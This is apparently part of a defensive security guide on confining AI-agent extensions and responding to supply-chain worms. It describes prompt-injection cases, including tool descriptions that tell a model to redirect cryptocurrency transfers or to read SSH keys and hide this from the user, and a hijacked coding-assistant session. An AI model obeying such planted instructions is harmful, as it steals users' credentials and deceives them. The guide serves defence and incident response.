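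If a skill tells the agent to follow a web page, the reviewer can save the page, read it, and put the copy in the skill's folder. The link in SKILL.md should then point to the copy, so that the hash check covers the page's instructions too. If the saved page says to install a package, the reviewer should also specify an exact version.

With brand-landingpage, the agent would have kept using the page as it was before AIR changed it. The agent could still reach the original page through a search or another link, so this defense is stronger if the owner also restricts which sites the agent can contact.

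The main drawback is that saved documentation becomes outdated, which is a real problem for new software. The reason given in brand-landingpage for relying on the online version sounded sensible. The owner can download the page again at each update and compare it with the saved copy, as with any other file.

An agent's owner can only partly ensure that a remote tool server runs what was reviewed. The owner can save the names, descriptions and input schemas of the server's tools and have the agent's software reject the connection if any of them change. This would catch a new description with an instruction to send the contents of a settings file, but not a server that keeps its descriptions and starts copying the data it receives. For sensitive data, a local server with pinned code is easier to check.

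### OpenClaw's update prompt and Agent Plugins 1.0

OpenClaw's plugin updater has a more limited check. It keeps a hash of the installed package and asks the owner to confirm if a later download does not match. This is most useful when the version number is the same, because the contents of a published version should never change. A new version should have a different hash, so a mismatch is little evidence of whether it is safe. The owner also has to decide during the update, when approving it is the easiest way to finish. A prompt that showed the changed files would be more helpful than one that shows only that the hash is different. A check during updates also cannot detect changes that another program later makes to the installed files.

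Vaughan reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Anysphere (the maker of Cursor) published Agent Plugins 1.0 on August 6, 2026. This specification defines a common format for packaging skills and MCP server settings, so that different agents can use the same plugin. One tool could then hash the plugins of several agents.

A recorded hash protects the user only if the agent checks it, whatever the specification requires. An owner can test this by installing a harmless plugin from a pinned source, changing one character in its files and restarting the agent. If the agent loads the plugin without a warning, the owner needs a separate hash check. An agent that passes this test could still install the wrong commit, so the owner should also compare a fresh installation with the reviewed copy.

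## Confining extensions while they run

Some harmful extensions will pass every review, so owners also need to limit what an extension can do while it runs. To steal a credential, an extension has to read it and then send it somewhere. Blocking either step prevents the theft, and blocking both gives some protection if one block fails.

The limits have to be outside the model. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) points out that an agent may request an operation because the user asked for it, because a tool description recommended it, or because a document contained a hidden instruction. The tool call can look the same in all three cases.

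### A separate process or account

A plugin in its own process could not simply read the Gateway's memory. But if both processes ran under one account, the plugin could still open the same files and, on Linux, usually read the Gateway's environment variables. A skill's script already runs in a separate process, but Auth0, which sells login software, notes in *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* that every skill could read the one plain-text file where OpenClaw kept its API keys.

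Running the Gateway under its own account gives more protection, because a malicious plugin then can't open the private files in the owner's account. The program hidden in the MemOS plugin would not have found the owner's SSH keys. It could still have found the Gateway's tokens and sent them to the attacker, because a separate account does not restrict network access. The account is easy to create, but the owner then has to share every folder that the agent should use.

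### Containers and OpenClaw's sandbox

A container gives a process its own view of the files, the network and other processes, but it shares the host's kernel, the central part of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel or the container software can let hostile code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape harder, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly.

OpenClaw can run the agent's tools in a sandbox, but this is off by default. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, when an owner turns the sandbox on with Docker or Podman, two container programs, the container has no network connection by default. Its root file system is also read-only, and its processes run as an ordinary user without any of the special privileges that Linux can grant.

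Three other settings affect how much this protects:

- **Mode.** With `all`, every session uses the sandbox. With `non-main`, the owner's main chat still runs on the host.
- **Scope.** By default, all of an agent's sessions share one container, so a script that runs in one chat can leave files for the next. The `session` scope gives each session its own.
- **Workspace access.** By default, the container can't see the agent's workspace folder. The owner can make the folder readable or writable.

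A malicious script in the default container could not read the host's credential files or contact a server. It could still return false output to the model and damage any folder the owner had made writable. OpenClaw's documentation calls the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary".

The default sandbox also stops many harmless skills from working. A weather skill needs the network, and a skill written in JavaScript needs Node.js, which the default image lacks. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* explains that installing Node.js during container setup requires network access, a writable root and the root user. Allowing all three would undo most of the default protection, so it is better to build an image with Node.js beforehand.

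The owner should also switch off elevated mode, which lets authorized users run commands outside an ordinary sandbox.

### Why the sandbox does not confine a native plugin

OpenClaw's *What gets sandboxed* lists the Gateway among the parts that stay on the host. Native plugins run inside the Gateway, so even the strictest sandbox settings don't confine them. The MemOS plugin, for example, would have worked just as well with `mode: "all"`.

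Claude Code has a similar gap. Its built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but Anthropic warns that file tools, MCP servers and hooks still run directly on the host. Anthropic provides a separate sandbox program that can enclose all of Claude Code or a standalone MCP server.

To confine a native plugin, the owner has to confine the whole Gateway. Docker, which makes container software, describes running all of OpenClaw in one of its sandboxes. OpenClaw can then read and write only the workspace folder, and its network traffic goes through a proxy, a relay program that filters connections. This protects the rest of the computer, but the plugin still shares the sandbox with the Gateway's tokens and conversations. If an owner needs a plugin but doesn't fully trust it, running it in a second Gateway with its own accounts is safer.

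If the Gateway runs in a Docker container and also uses OpenClaw's Docker sandbox, it needs access to the host's Docker socket, which programs use to control Docker. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* warns that giving a sandbox this socket "effectively hands host control to the sandbox". A malicious plugin in the containerized Gateway would have the same control. Running the Gateway in a virtual machine with its own copy of Docker avoids this, because the plugin could then take over only the virtual machine.

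### The 39 container advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues count two Critical and 14 High advisories among the 39 about OpenClaw's container boundary. They conclude that OpenClaw itself did not enforce isolation, which depended on how the container was configured.

OpenClaw used to pass the settings for shared folders, networking and security profiles to Docker without checking them. Its programmers assumed that a trusted operator had written those settings, but a malicious plugin or an agent session with write access to the configuration could also have changed them. Docker's defaults gave some protection, but OpenClaw did not block settings that removed it.

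The fix added 691 lines of code and deleted six, mostly to give OpenClaw a check it had never had. OpenClaw now blocks attempts to share sensitive system folders and common credential folders with a container. It checks each path again after following any links, and owners can't turn off the list of forbidden folders.

A sandbox can fail to confine code if that code, or a plugin running outside the sandbox, can change its settings. Limits should be stored where neither can write. OpenClaw does this for sessions on a paired machine. The machine can run each session in its own container, and its local settings enforce this regardless of what the Gateway requests.

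### File and network limits

A container should receive only the folders that the extension needs, with read-only access where possible. If the extension has to save results, the owner can give it one empty folder. The extension can still read or corrupt whatever the owner shares, so sharing a home folder removes most of the container's protection.

OpenClaw's `tools.fs.workspaceOnly` setting keeps its file tools inside the workspace but doesn't restrict shell commands. OpenClaw's tool policy has a similar limit because it allows or denies tools only by name. If an owner denies the "write" tool but allows the shell tool, the agent can still write files with a shell command. A read-only agent therefore needs either no shell or a sandbox that blocks writing.

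Network limits are the best protection against theft because they keep an extension from sending a stolen password to an attacker. The simplest rule is to block all network access. An extension that needs a service can connect through a proxy that permits only that service's address.

Data can still leave through a permitted service, as it did through Hugging Face in the attack on Claude Code. A narrow list of permitted addresses works well for a company's own database server, but poorly for a site where anyone can open an account. The list also needs upkeep, because services change their addresses and an extension may then fail in a confusing way.

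### Credentials held by a broker

Many extensions need a credential for their normal work, so the owner can't simply withhold it. The owner can instead keep the real credential in a broker, which is a separate program. The extension then asks the broker to perform an operation, or receives a temporary credential that permits only a few operations.

OpenClaw uses this method for its cloud workers, which are rented machines that each do the coding work of one session and are then discarded. For each assignment, a worker receives a new credential that expires after ten minutes, and the Gateway stores only a hash of it. The worker can make only a fixed set of calls to the Gateway, none of which gives it an operator's powers. The model provider's key stays on the Gateway, which forwards the worker's requests to the model.

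If malicious code on a worker stole the worker's credential, the attacker would have minutes to use it, whereas an ordinary API key may work until somebody notices the theft. The attacker also could not use the credential to change the Gateway's settings. But the credential's short lifetime gives little protection while the malicious code is still running, because the code can use it as the worker does.

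Cloud workers can also hold a more valuable credential, the Gateway's shared GitHub access token. According to OpenClaw's *Cloud worker security model*, a worker receives this token for each turn, and any process under the worker's account can read it, including background commands left over from earlier turns. OpenClaw relies on the cloud provider's firewall to restrict the worker's outbound traffic. Unless the owner restricts that traffic, a malicious package on a worker could send the token and the project's code to an attacker. The token should cover only the repositories the agent works on.

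Native plugins remain a risk to the Gateway. OpenClaw's *Worker* lists the shell and file tools as the tools that run on the cloud machine. A plugin loaded into the Gateway still runs alongside the credentials that the workers never receive.

Cloud workers take considerable effort to set up. According to OpenClaw's *Cloud Workers*, the owner needs a cloud account, a supported version of Node.js on each machine, and a project in a Git repository, because ordinary folders don't work. The Gateway also needs an address that workers can reach over the internet. This exposes its connections, the part of OpenClaw with the most advisories. The sample setup installs Node.js by downloading a script and running it as root without checking its hash. A previously reviewed machine image would be safer.

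### The 77 command-filter advisories

OpenClaw's command filter, which checks each shell command against a list of permitted ones, accounts for 77 advisories.

Suwansathit and colleagues examined three of these flaws. The developers fixed each one separately between February 22 and 24, but all three came from the same design error. The filter predicted from a command's text which program would run and with which options, but it reproduced only part of the rules that the shell and the program used to interpret that text. Wherever its interpretation differed from theirs, the filter could approve one action while the machine performed another.

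Fixing the known differences one at a time doesn't solve this, because Unix programs have many conventions and can call one another in countless combinations. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that the filter reject any command it can't fully interpret. They also suggest that OpenClaw start permitted programs directly and pass them a list of inputs, so that no shell can reinterpret the text.

Even a perfect filter would control only which programs start. If it permits Python, it has no control over what a Python script then does. A filter can prevent accidents and record what the agent tried to do, but a sandbox has to limit what a running program can do.

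### Human approval

Approval means a person must agree before an action takes place. It works best for rare actions that are easy to understand and hard to undo, such as sending an email to a new address or paying an invoice.

According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a command runs on the host only if the general policy and the list of permitted commands both allow it and any required approval has been given. If two settings conflict, the stricter one applies. Owners who want approval prompts have to turn them on.

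An approval should cover exactly what the person saw. For commands on paired machines, OpenClaw ties the approval to the full request and, where possible, to one particular script. If it can't identify a single script file, it refuses the command. On a cloud worker, a person's approval permits one execution, and the worker rechecks the command, folder and environment just before running it.

A person may still approve something harmful. The prompt might show only the name of a script, and few people will open the script to read it. People also become less careful as the number of prompts grows, which is known as approval fatigue. Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and each answer takes 15 seconds. The owner spends ten minutes a day on approvals and gives 10,000 answers in 250 working days. If only one of those requests is malicious, the owner may approve it out of habit after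 approving thousands of harmless ones.

A sandbox reduces the number of approval prompts because routine commands can do little harm inside it, but this works only if the sandbox is running. If the sandbox can't start, Anthropic's Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Owners who rely on the sandbox instead of prompts should set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` to make this failure an error.

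Approvals also interrupt work that the owner wanted to leave unattended, because an agent that needs permission overnight has to wait until someone is awake to give it.

### Permissions that the extension declares

The limits described so far depend on the owner knowing what access an extension needs. A permission manifest, a file in which the extension's author lists that access, would save the owner much of the work of finding out. Phone apps have had such lists for years, but MCP has no equivalent.

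*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines the rule that such a system should enforce, which it calls privilege boundedness. In simplified notation,

effective permissions ⊆ permissions granted to the agent ∩ permissions declared by the tool.

If the agent may read and write files but the tool declares only read access, the tool can only read them. If the tool declares network access that the owner never gave the agent, the tool gets no network access.

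*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) restricts what MCP servers can do while they run. A manifest lists general capabilities, such as "read files" or "connect to the network". When the server starts, the user approves access to specific resources, such as a single folder or web address. The system then runs the server in a Docker container with only those permissions, so the server's code doesn't have to change.

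A manifest's specific approvals matter more than its general list of capabilities. Among 296 popular servers, 83.1% needed outgoing network access and 79.6% needed to read environment variables, which often contain API keys. A thief needs the same two capabilities, so a manifest that listed only general capabilities would permit most thefts.

#### How accurate the manifests were

Few existing servers have manifests, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write them from the source code. One model drafted five manifests for each server, and a second combined them. Generating two sets for the 296 servers cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per manifest.

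They then sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers, but 74% of the developers never replied and a few cases were still under discussion. The paper reports 80.9% accuracy. The percentages imply that this figure is based on only 21 answers, with 17 developers accepting the manifest and four rejecting it.

As a second check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, which took about 20 minutes each. The generated manifest matched the handwritten one exactly for 28 servers. For the other 20, the model left out 23 capabilities in total and added six unnecessary ones. Most of the mistakes were therefore of the safer kind, since a missing capability only makes the server fail until somebody corrects the manifest, while an unnecessary one gives a malicious server more access.

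#### Which attacks it stopped

The researchers first wrote a server to steal an SSH key. It succeeded without the container. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. When file access was also limited, it could not read the key.

They also tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. They report that the system stopped eight, failed to stop five, and stopped only some forms of the attack by the remaining one. The eight included a fake Google Maps server that secretly contacted a different address.

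The five failures show the limits of permissions. In one, a time server's description contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with another tool. The time server needed no extra access for this, and the other tool was allowed to make transfers. In another, a flaw let an attacker tamper with a query to a database that the server was supposed to use.

The results are probably better than most users would get. A tester who understood the experiment approved the permissions, and ordinary users would sometimes approve too much. The sample is also small, and the attackers had not designed their servers to get around this system.

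The container added 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to a server's start time. After that, it delayed each operation by an average of 0.6 milliseconds on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds on Linux, which nobody would notice beside the seconds a model takes to answer. Writing and approving permissions is a much greater burden.

The system downloads and installs the server's package before it blocks the network, so an install script could run with network access. Owners who copy this approach should install the package in advance, with no credentials present, and start the container from the finished image.

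#### What formal proofs add

Bhardwaj's SkillFortify analyzes skills before installation, and it also includes a design for restricting them while they run. The design uses object capabilities, an old idea in which code can use a resource only if it has been given a reference to that resource. Bhardwaj proves that in such an environment, a skill can never gain more access than its declared permissions lead to, even by combining them.

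The proof assumes an environment with no other way to reach a resource. An ordinary shell doesn't meet that condition, since any command can name any file. Bhardwaj describes how enforcement would work but tests only the analysis done before installation. The paper reports a median of 27 milliseconds to plan an installation with 1,000 components, which doesn't include the overhead of enforcing limits. AgentBound has no comparable proof, but it has run real servers.

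### A configuration for an email-reading extension

Suppose an OpenClaw owner wants a daily summary of new mail and uses an extension for it, a hypothetical local tool server called "mail" with two tools, `list_messages` and `read_message`. The server will read text written by strangers, so the owner should expect prompt injection. The server itself may also be malicious.

OpenClaw lists commands, file tools and a browser among the things it sandboxes, but not tool servers. The owner therefore puts this server in its own container. A small broker program in a second container holds the mailbox credential, which permits only reading. The broker accepts only requests to list or read messages, adds the credential to them, and forwards them to the mail service.

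The owner first creates a network with no route to the internet:

```
docker network create --internal mail-only
```

The broker joins this network and an ordinary one. The mail server joins only `mail-only`, so the broker is its one way out. The owner saves these limits in a script called `run-mail.sh`:

```
#!/bin/sh
exec docker run --rm -i --pull never --network mail-only \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp --cap-drop ALL \
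  --security-opt no-new-privileges --user 10001:10001 \
  --memory 256m --pids-limit 64 "$@"
```

The container shares no folders with the host and can write only to a temporary folder that disappears when the container stops. OpenClaw's settings for the tool server call this script with the hash of the reviewed image. The script should belong to a different account from the Gateway's, so that the agent can't edit it.

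A separate agent then uses the server. Its settings adapt OpenClaw's example of an agent without file or shell access:

```json5
{
  agents: {
    entries: {
      mail: {
        workspace: "~/.openclaw/workspace-mail",
        sandbox: { mode: "all", scope: "session", workspaceAccess: "none" },
        tools: { allow: ["mail__list_messages", "mail__read_message"] },
      },
    },
  },
  tools: {
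    elevated: { enabled: false },
    sessions: { visibility: "self" },
    sandbox: {
      tools: { alsoAllow: ["mail__list_messages", "mail__read_message"] },
    },
  },
}
```

The agent can call only the two named tools. OpenClaw also accepts the pattern `mail__*`, but that would allow any tool added in a later version, such as one for sending mail. The tool names appear twice because sandboxed sessions have a second list of permitted tools. The sandbox has little effect at first, but it will confine any shell or file tool that the owner allows later.

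The `visibility` setting stops other agents on the same Gateway from reading this agent's sessions. Without it, those agents would have access to private mail and be exposed to hostile text in that mail. The setting applies to every agent, so the owner can no longer have one agent look up another's conversations.

A hostile email can still make the summary wrong, for example by causing the model to leave out an important message or include a link that sends private text to an attacker when the owner clicks it. The agent also can't answer mail, save attachments or check a calendar. An owner who wants replies could add a tool that only saves drafts, then send the drafts by hand.

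None of this would confine the extension if it were a native plugin. The owner would then need a separate Gateway in a virtual machine, with no other accounts connected to it.

### Testing that each limit holds

A wrong setting often produces no error, so the owner should try to break each limit before connecting a real mailbox. The same script can start a shell inside the container, with `$IMAGE` standing for the image's hash:

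```
./run-mail.sh --entrypoint sh "$IMAGE" -c '
  id -u
  env
  ls -R /home
  touch /usr/test
  wget -T 5 -O - https://example.com'
```

This works only if the image includes a shell and wget, a download program. The output should show the user number 10001, a list of variables without any credentials, and none of the owner's files, and the last two commands should fail with errors. An error can also mean that a command is missing, so the owner should also run the wget line in an ordinary container, where it should succeed.

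The remaining tests use a test mailbox with invented messages.

| Limit | Test | Result if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The broker permits only reading | From inside the container, ask the broker to list messages, then to delete one | The list arrives; the broker refuses the deletion |
| The credential can only read | From the broker's container, ask the mail service directly to delete a message | The service refuses |
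| The credential expires | Save a copy of a temporary credential and try it after its stated lifetime | The service refuses |
| The agent has only two tools | Run `openclaw sandbox explain --agent mail` and check the tools in a new session | Only the two mail tools are available |
| Other agents can't read the mail sessions | Have another agent search for an unusual phrase from a test message | It finds nothing |
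| The sandbox fails safely | Allow the shell tool temporarily, stop Docker, and have the agent run a harmless command | The command fails and does not run on the host |

In the tool test, an agent's refusal to run a shell command is weak evidence that it can't run one. The model may have refused to use a tool it has, and might use that tool after reading a hostile email. The list of available tools is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how the model responds.

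OpenClaw's `openclaw security audit` command can report settings that have since become less strict, but it can't check the owner's broker or script, so the owner should repeat these tests after each update to OpenClaw, Docker or the mail server, and whenever somebody adds a tool to the agent.

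## Responding to a malicious extension or dependency

The owner of a machine that has run a malicious extension or package should assume that the attacker has every secret the machine could read and may still control the machine. The response has seven steps, most of which depend on records made before the incident.

| Step | What to do | What the owner needs from before |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolate | Stop every affected machine | A list of machines that run agents; recovery keys for encrypted disks |
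| 2. Preserve evidence | Copy the disk; export logs from GitHub and cloud accounts | Logs kept somewhere other than the machine |
| 3. Establish what ran | Find the malicious version and the dates it was installed | Lockfiles in Git; a dated list of installations |
| 4. Remove persistence | Find what the malware added to settings, repositories and accounts | A copy of the agent's normal settings |
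| 5. Replace credentials | Revoke old ones and create new ones from a clean machine | A list of credentials and where to revoke each |
| 6. Rebuild | Reinstall the system and restore the documents | A backup that the machine can't alter; hashes of approved extensions |
| 7. Warn others | Tell users, colleagues, the registry and any authority | Their contact details |

Some steps can overlap. The owner can revoke old credentials as soon as every affected machine is off, but shouldn't add new ones to a repository until step 4 is done, because a build workflow the attacker planted could steal those too.

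### Tensorlake and the danger of revoking tokens first

A compromise of the npm package tensorlake, a toolkit for Tensorlake's sandboxes and cloud services, shows why responders should deal with the affected machine before revoking stolen credentials. The usual advice is to revoke them immediately.

The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports that someone pushed malicious files to Tensorlake's main branch under a maintainer's name on October 7, 2026, at 01:20 UTC. A day later, the project's release workflow published them as version 0.5.144. The security company Socket published *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* at 02:54 UTC on October 8, and npm has since removed that version. The malware was a variant of the ChainDrop worm, which uses stolen tokens to infect more packages.

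As with keyv 6.0.0, checking the provenance attestation would not have exposed this release. Socket found that the worm also builds attestations for the packages it infects. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that those attestations are cryptographically valid.

The malware also left a monitor running that repeatedly checked whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If the owner revoked the token, the monitor ran code supplied by the attacker. Cross says this code deletes the user's home directory, and gives the commands for Linux and Windows. The Hacker News, drawing on the analyses by Socket and StepSecurity, says only that the code was "likely" destructive.

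The deletion is plausible because a related worm could do the same in May 2026, when it infected packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. Akamai, a network and security company, found that revoking the stolen token there made a background program wipe the home directory. Cross may have carried this detail over from the earlier attack, but an owner loses little by assuming it also applies to Tensorlake.

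### Stopping the machine

Cross advises disconnecting the machine from the network and then stopping the monitor. That should work for Tensorlake, but disconnecting could set off other malware. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) analyzes SANDWORM_MODE, a worm from February 2026 that could destroy the user's files if it failed both to spread and to send out stolen data. Cutting the network would cause both failures. The destructive routine was switched off in the samples that Raj's *SANDWORM_MODE* (2026) examined, but an owner can't know during an incident which version is on the machine.

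Most owners are safer holding down the power button until the computer turns off. This gives the malware no time to react, but it erases the computer's memory, which may hold the only copy of some malicious code. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the owner can suspend the virtual machine instead, which stops every program inside it and keeps its memory for later study.

Some machines, such as a shared build server, can't be turned off right away. The security bulletin Borecraft (2026) lists the files that the TanStack malware's monitor used on Linux and macOS, and recommends stopping the monitor and deleting those files before revoking any token. The owner should copy the files first, as evidence.

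The same token may be on several machines, each with its own monitor, so every monitor should be off before anyone revokes the token. But the search for monitors shouldn't take hours, because the attacker can use the token in the meantime. If a stolen token can publish a popular package, I would revoke it after a few minutes even if the search is unfinished, since a backup can restore a home directory but can't undo infections on other people's machines.

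### Keeping evidence and finding out what ran

The owner should start the computer from another device before copying the disk, so that the installed system and its malware don't run. The copy should include npm's cache, because it may still hold the malicious package after the registry has deleted it. On an OpenClaw machine, the session transcripts are also valuable because they record the tool calls that a malicious skill caused the model to make, though not what a native plugin did by itself.

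The owner of a compromised GitHub account should export its security log and a list of branches before deleting anything, because evidence can disappear quickly. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes an attacker who has used stolen GitHub tokens since September 15, 2026, to add a workflow called `sync-check` to every repository that each token can reach. The workflow tries to print the repository's secrets into its log. The attacker's program downloads the log and deletes the record of the run seconds later. The branches the attacker planted often remain, and McCarthy and Ramati recovered more than 13,500 of them from over 850 accounts.

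To find out when a project started using a bad version, the owner can search the history of its lockfile:

```
git log -S'tensorlake-0.5.144.tgz' -- package-lock.json
```

Searching the lockfile's commit history for the malicious version lists the commits that added or removed it. The search doesn't show which machines installed that version, and it misses installations that bypassed the lockfile, so a separate dated list of installations is worth keeping. Checking only the current version can miss past exposure. The malicious MemOS releases alternated with clean ones, so a machine with a clean version now may have run a malicious one earlier.

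Logs also have to go back far enough to include the installation. SANDWORM_MODE waited 48 to 96 hours on developers' computers before it started its main attack, and CrowdStrike warns that some systems may have discarded the record of the installation by then. Keeping logs for ninety days would easily cover that delay.

Security software may not raise an alarm. Of the 14 worm behaviors CrowdStrike investigated, nine produced a usable signal, but only two were distinctive enough for customer alerts. The worm's activity looked much like ordinary work because coding agents and build systems also run commands, change settings and publish packages.

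### Why uninstalling is not enough

Uninstalling a package deletes its own files, but not what it has written elsewhere. Akamai notes that the Claude Code hooks and VS Code tasks the TanStack malware adds survive `npm uninstall`. An advisory in OSV's *MAL 2026 4283*, about another malicious npm package, tells owners to treat the whole computer as compromised and to replace its secrets from a different computer.

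The SANDWORM_MODE worm came in 19 packages, most of which imitated popular ones, with names such as claud-code and suport-color. According to Raj, the worm put a malicious tool server in a hidden folder and added it to the settings of every coding assistant it found. The server's tool descriptions contained instructions for the model to read SSH keys and cloud credentials, pass them to the server, and not mention this to the user.

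The server saved those credentials in `~/.dev-utils/.cache/`. Raj found no code that sent this cache to the attacker, but SC Media reports that the worm later sent the credentials out with its other stolen data. The owner should assume they were stolen. If the cache still exists, it is useful evidence of what the assistant gave the server.

The worm also added hooks to Git's template folder, so Git would copy them into every repository the developer later created or cloned. At each commit or push, these hooks sent any npm tokens they found to the attacker and restored a malicious dependency if someone had removed it.

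| Where to look | What to look for |
|---|---|
| `~/.claude/settings.json`, `~/.claude.json` and `.claude/settings.json` in each repository | Unknown hooks and tool servers |
| `~/.cursor/mcp.json`, `~/.windsurf/mcp.json`, `~/.continue/config.json` and Claude Desktop's settings | Unknown entries under `mcpServers` |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` in each repository | Tasks that run when someone opens the folder |
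| `~/.git-templates/`, the `init.templateDir` setting and `.git/hooks` in each repository | Hooks that nobody on the team wrote |
| `.github/workflows/` on every branch | New or changed workflows, even with ordinary names such as `ci.yml` |
| `openclaw.json`, `BOOT.md`, and the skill, plugin and hook folders | Anything that differs from the approved copy |
| User services on Linux, LaunchAgents on a Mac, the Startup folder on Windows | Programs that start by themselves, such as `gh-token-monitor` |
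| Python's `site-packages` folder | Unknown `.pth` files, which can run code whenever Python starts |

Phoenix Security's *Sha1-Hulud / Shai-Hulud* lists several of these places for related worms. CrowdStrike saw different names for the hidden server folder, so searching for `.dev-utils` alone could miss it. Comparing the settings with a copy saved before the infection is more reliable.

If the disk copy is available at `/mnt/copy`, this command finds many of the files to read:

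```
find /mnt/copy \( -path '*/.claude*.json' \
  -o -path '*/.claude/settings*.json' \
  -o -path '*/.vscode/tasks.json' \
  -o -path '*/.cursor/mcp.json' \
  -o -path '*/.windsurf/mcp.json' \
  -o -path '*/.git-templates/*' \
  -o -name '*gh-token-monitor*' \) -print
```

Many of these files are legitimate, so a match is only a reason to inspect the file. The owner shouldn't ask the affected agent to do this, because its model may still be following the attacker's instructions.

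Repositories need the same inspection as the computer. According to StepSecurity, the Tensorlake malware wrote Claude Code and VS Code settings into the repositories it could reach, as ChainDrop did in August, so a colleague could run the malware just by opening one of them.

### The worm in about 100 internal repositories

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, described a larger intrusion at an unnamed software company in its September 2026 report. The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026) summarizes the case.

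An attacker took over a developer's active session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant suggested software that the attacker had tampered with, and someone accepted the suggestion. The attacker used the session to install a credential stealer from a poisoned PyPI package, and also stole GitHub tokens. Next, the attacker released a Shai-Hulud worm into about 100 internal repositories at the developer's company, where it stole secrets and product source code. The attacker also poisoned a package under the company's own name, which infected a second employee's computer when they downloaded it.

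Mandiant's public account doesn't explain how the attacker took over the session or say when this happened, so it is weak evidence about how assistants get hijacked. But it clearly shows why cleaning one laptop may not end an incident, since the second employee had trusted a package from their own company. A company in this position should stop all internal releases until it has checked every package published since the first infection.

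Mandiant recommends checking dependencies suggested by an assistant against an approved list and known hashes, keeping long-lived secrets away from extensions, and downloading packages through an internal repository. The repository also helps after an attack, because staff can use its logs to find which machines downloaded a bad version and can block that version for everyone in one place.

### Which credentials to replace first

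The owner should work from a computer that has neither installed the malicious package nor opened an affected repository. Creating a new key often leaves the old one working, so the owner has to revoke the old key as well. A sensible order is:

1. **npm, PyPI and GitHub tokens, SSH keys and connected GitHub apps.** An attacker can use these to infect other people within minutes.
2. **Cryptocurrency wallets.** The owner should move the funds to a new wallet, because a theft is usually irreversible. Anyone with large sums at risk should do this first, since SANDWORM_MODE sent wallet keys to the attacker as soon as it had collected them, without waiting for its delayed main attack.
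3. **Cloud, Kubernetes and Vault credentials.** These may give access to customer data and to further secrets.
4. **Email accounts and passwords saved in the browser.** The Tensorlake malware included a program that extracts browser data, so the owner should also sign out of all existing sessions.
5. **Model-provider keys and the agent's messaging logins.** For WhatsApp, the owner can remove the agent from the list of linked devices on the phone.

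Replacing only the credentials that a report mentions is risky. *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a Shai-Hulud variant that searches 469 places for credentials, including the settings of AI tools.

Attackers can use a low-priority key to get more powerful ones. LiteLLM is a program that passes requests to different model providers. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), attackers used a leaked LiteLLM master key that nobody had revoked to steal GitHub tokens and publish a malicious package on PyPI.

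The response also needs to cover old accounts. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reports that an attacker copied about 170 of the security company CrowdSec's private repositories through a former employee's account. After a theft like that, any password or key stored in the copied code also needs replacing.

### Rebuilding the machine

The safest way to rebuild is to erase the disk and reinstall the operating system. The owner shouldn't restore the whole home folder from a backup made after the infection, because most of the places listed in the table above are inside it. It is better to restore only documents, download clean copies of the repositories, and set up the agent again from its approved settings and extensions.

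An agent's notes and memories need a separate check, because a malicious skill may have saved an instruction there that the agent would read again after the rebuild. If the owner can't review all the notes, starting with empty ones is safer.

The backup has to be out of the malware's reach, because an attack that deletes the home directory could also delete the files on a backup drive that is always connected.

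### A timeline for one developer

Suppose a developer in California installed tensorlake 0.5.144 on the evening of October 7 (October 8 in UTC). The developer maintains three npm packages and runs OpenClaw on the same laptop.

| Time on October 8 | Action |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Reads about the compromise and forces the laptop off, along with a home server that uses the same GitHub token |
| 9:05 | Revokes the npm and GitHub credentials from a clean computer |
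| 9:20 | Finds a version of one package that they didn't publish, asks npm to remove it, and warns its users |
| 9:40 | Revokes the cloud keys, changes the email password and signs out of all browser sessions |
| 10:15 | Revokes the model-provider keys and unlinks the agent from WhatsApp |
| 11:00 | Exports GitHub's logs, then removes a planted workflow and unknown Claude Code hooks from two repositories |
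| 13:00 | Creates new credentials on the clean computer |
| 14:00 | Copies the laptop's disk, erases it and starts the reinstallation |

The developer warns users at 9:20, long before the rebuild, because the infected package could harm more people each hour it stays available. Copying the disk can wait until the afternoon because its contents don't change while the laptop is off.

### Who must be told

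The registry and the extension's author should be told first, because they can stop further installations. Colleagues who share a repository or a token need to know before they next open the project. The warning should include the exact versions, the dates, the files to look for, and instructions to stop any token monitor before revoking tokens. It should also mention copies elsewhere, since forks of the TrojanPony skills stayed on GitHub after the original account was gone.

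Companies may also have a legal duty to report the incident. Since September 11, 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Manufacturers are those who supply software or connected devices on the EU market as part of a commercial activity, even if the product is free. An incident counts as severe if it could put malicious code into the product or onto its users' systems, so a hijacked release would normally qualify.

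| Deadline | What the manufacturer must send |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | An early warning |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | A fuller notification |
| One month after that notification, for a severe incident | A final report |
| 14 days after a fix is available, for an exploited vulnerability | A final report |

The reports go through a single platform to the national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. If the developer in the timeline sold a product that included the infected package, the early warning would be due by about 9:20 the next morning.

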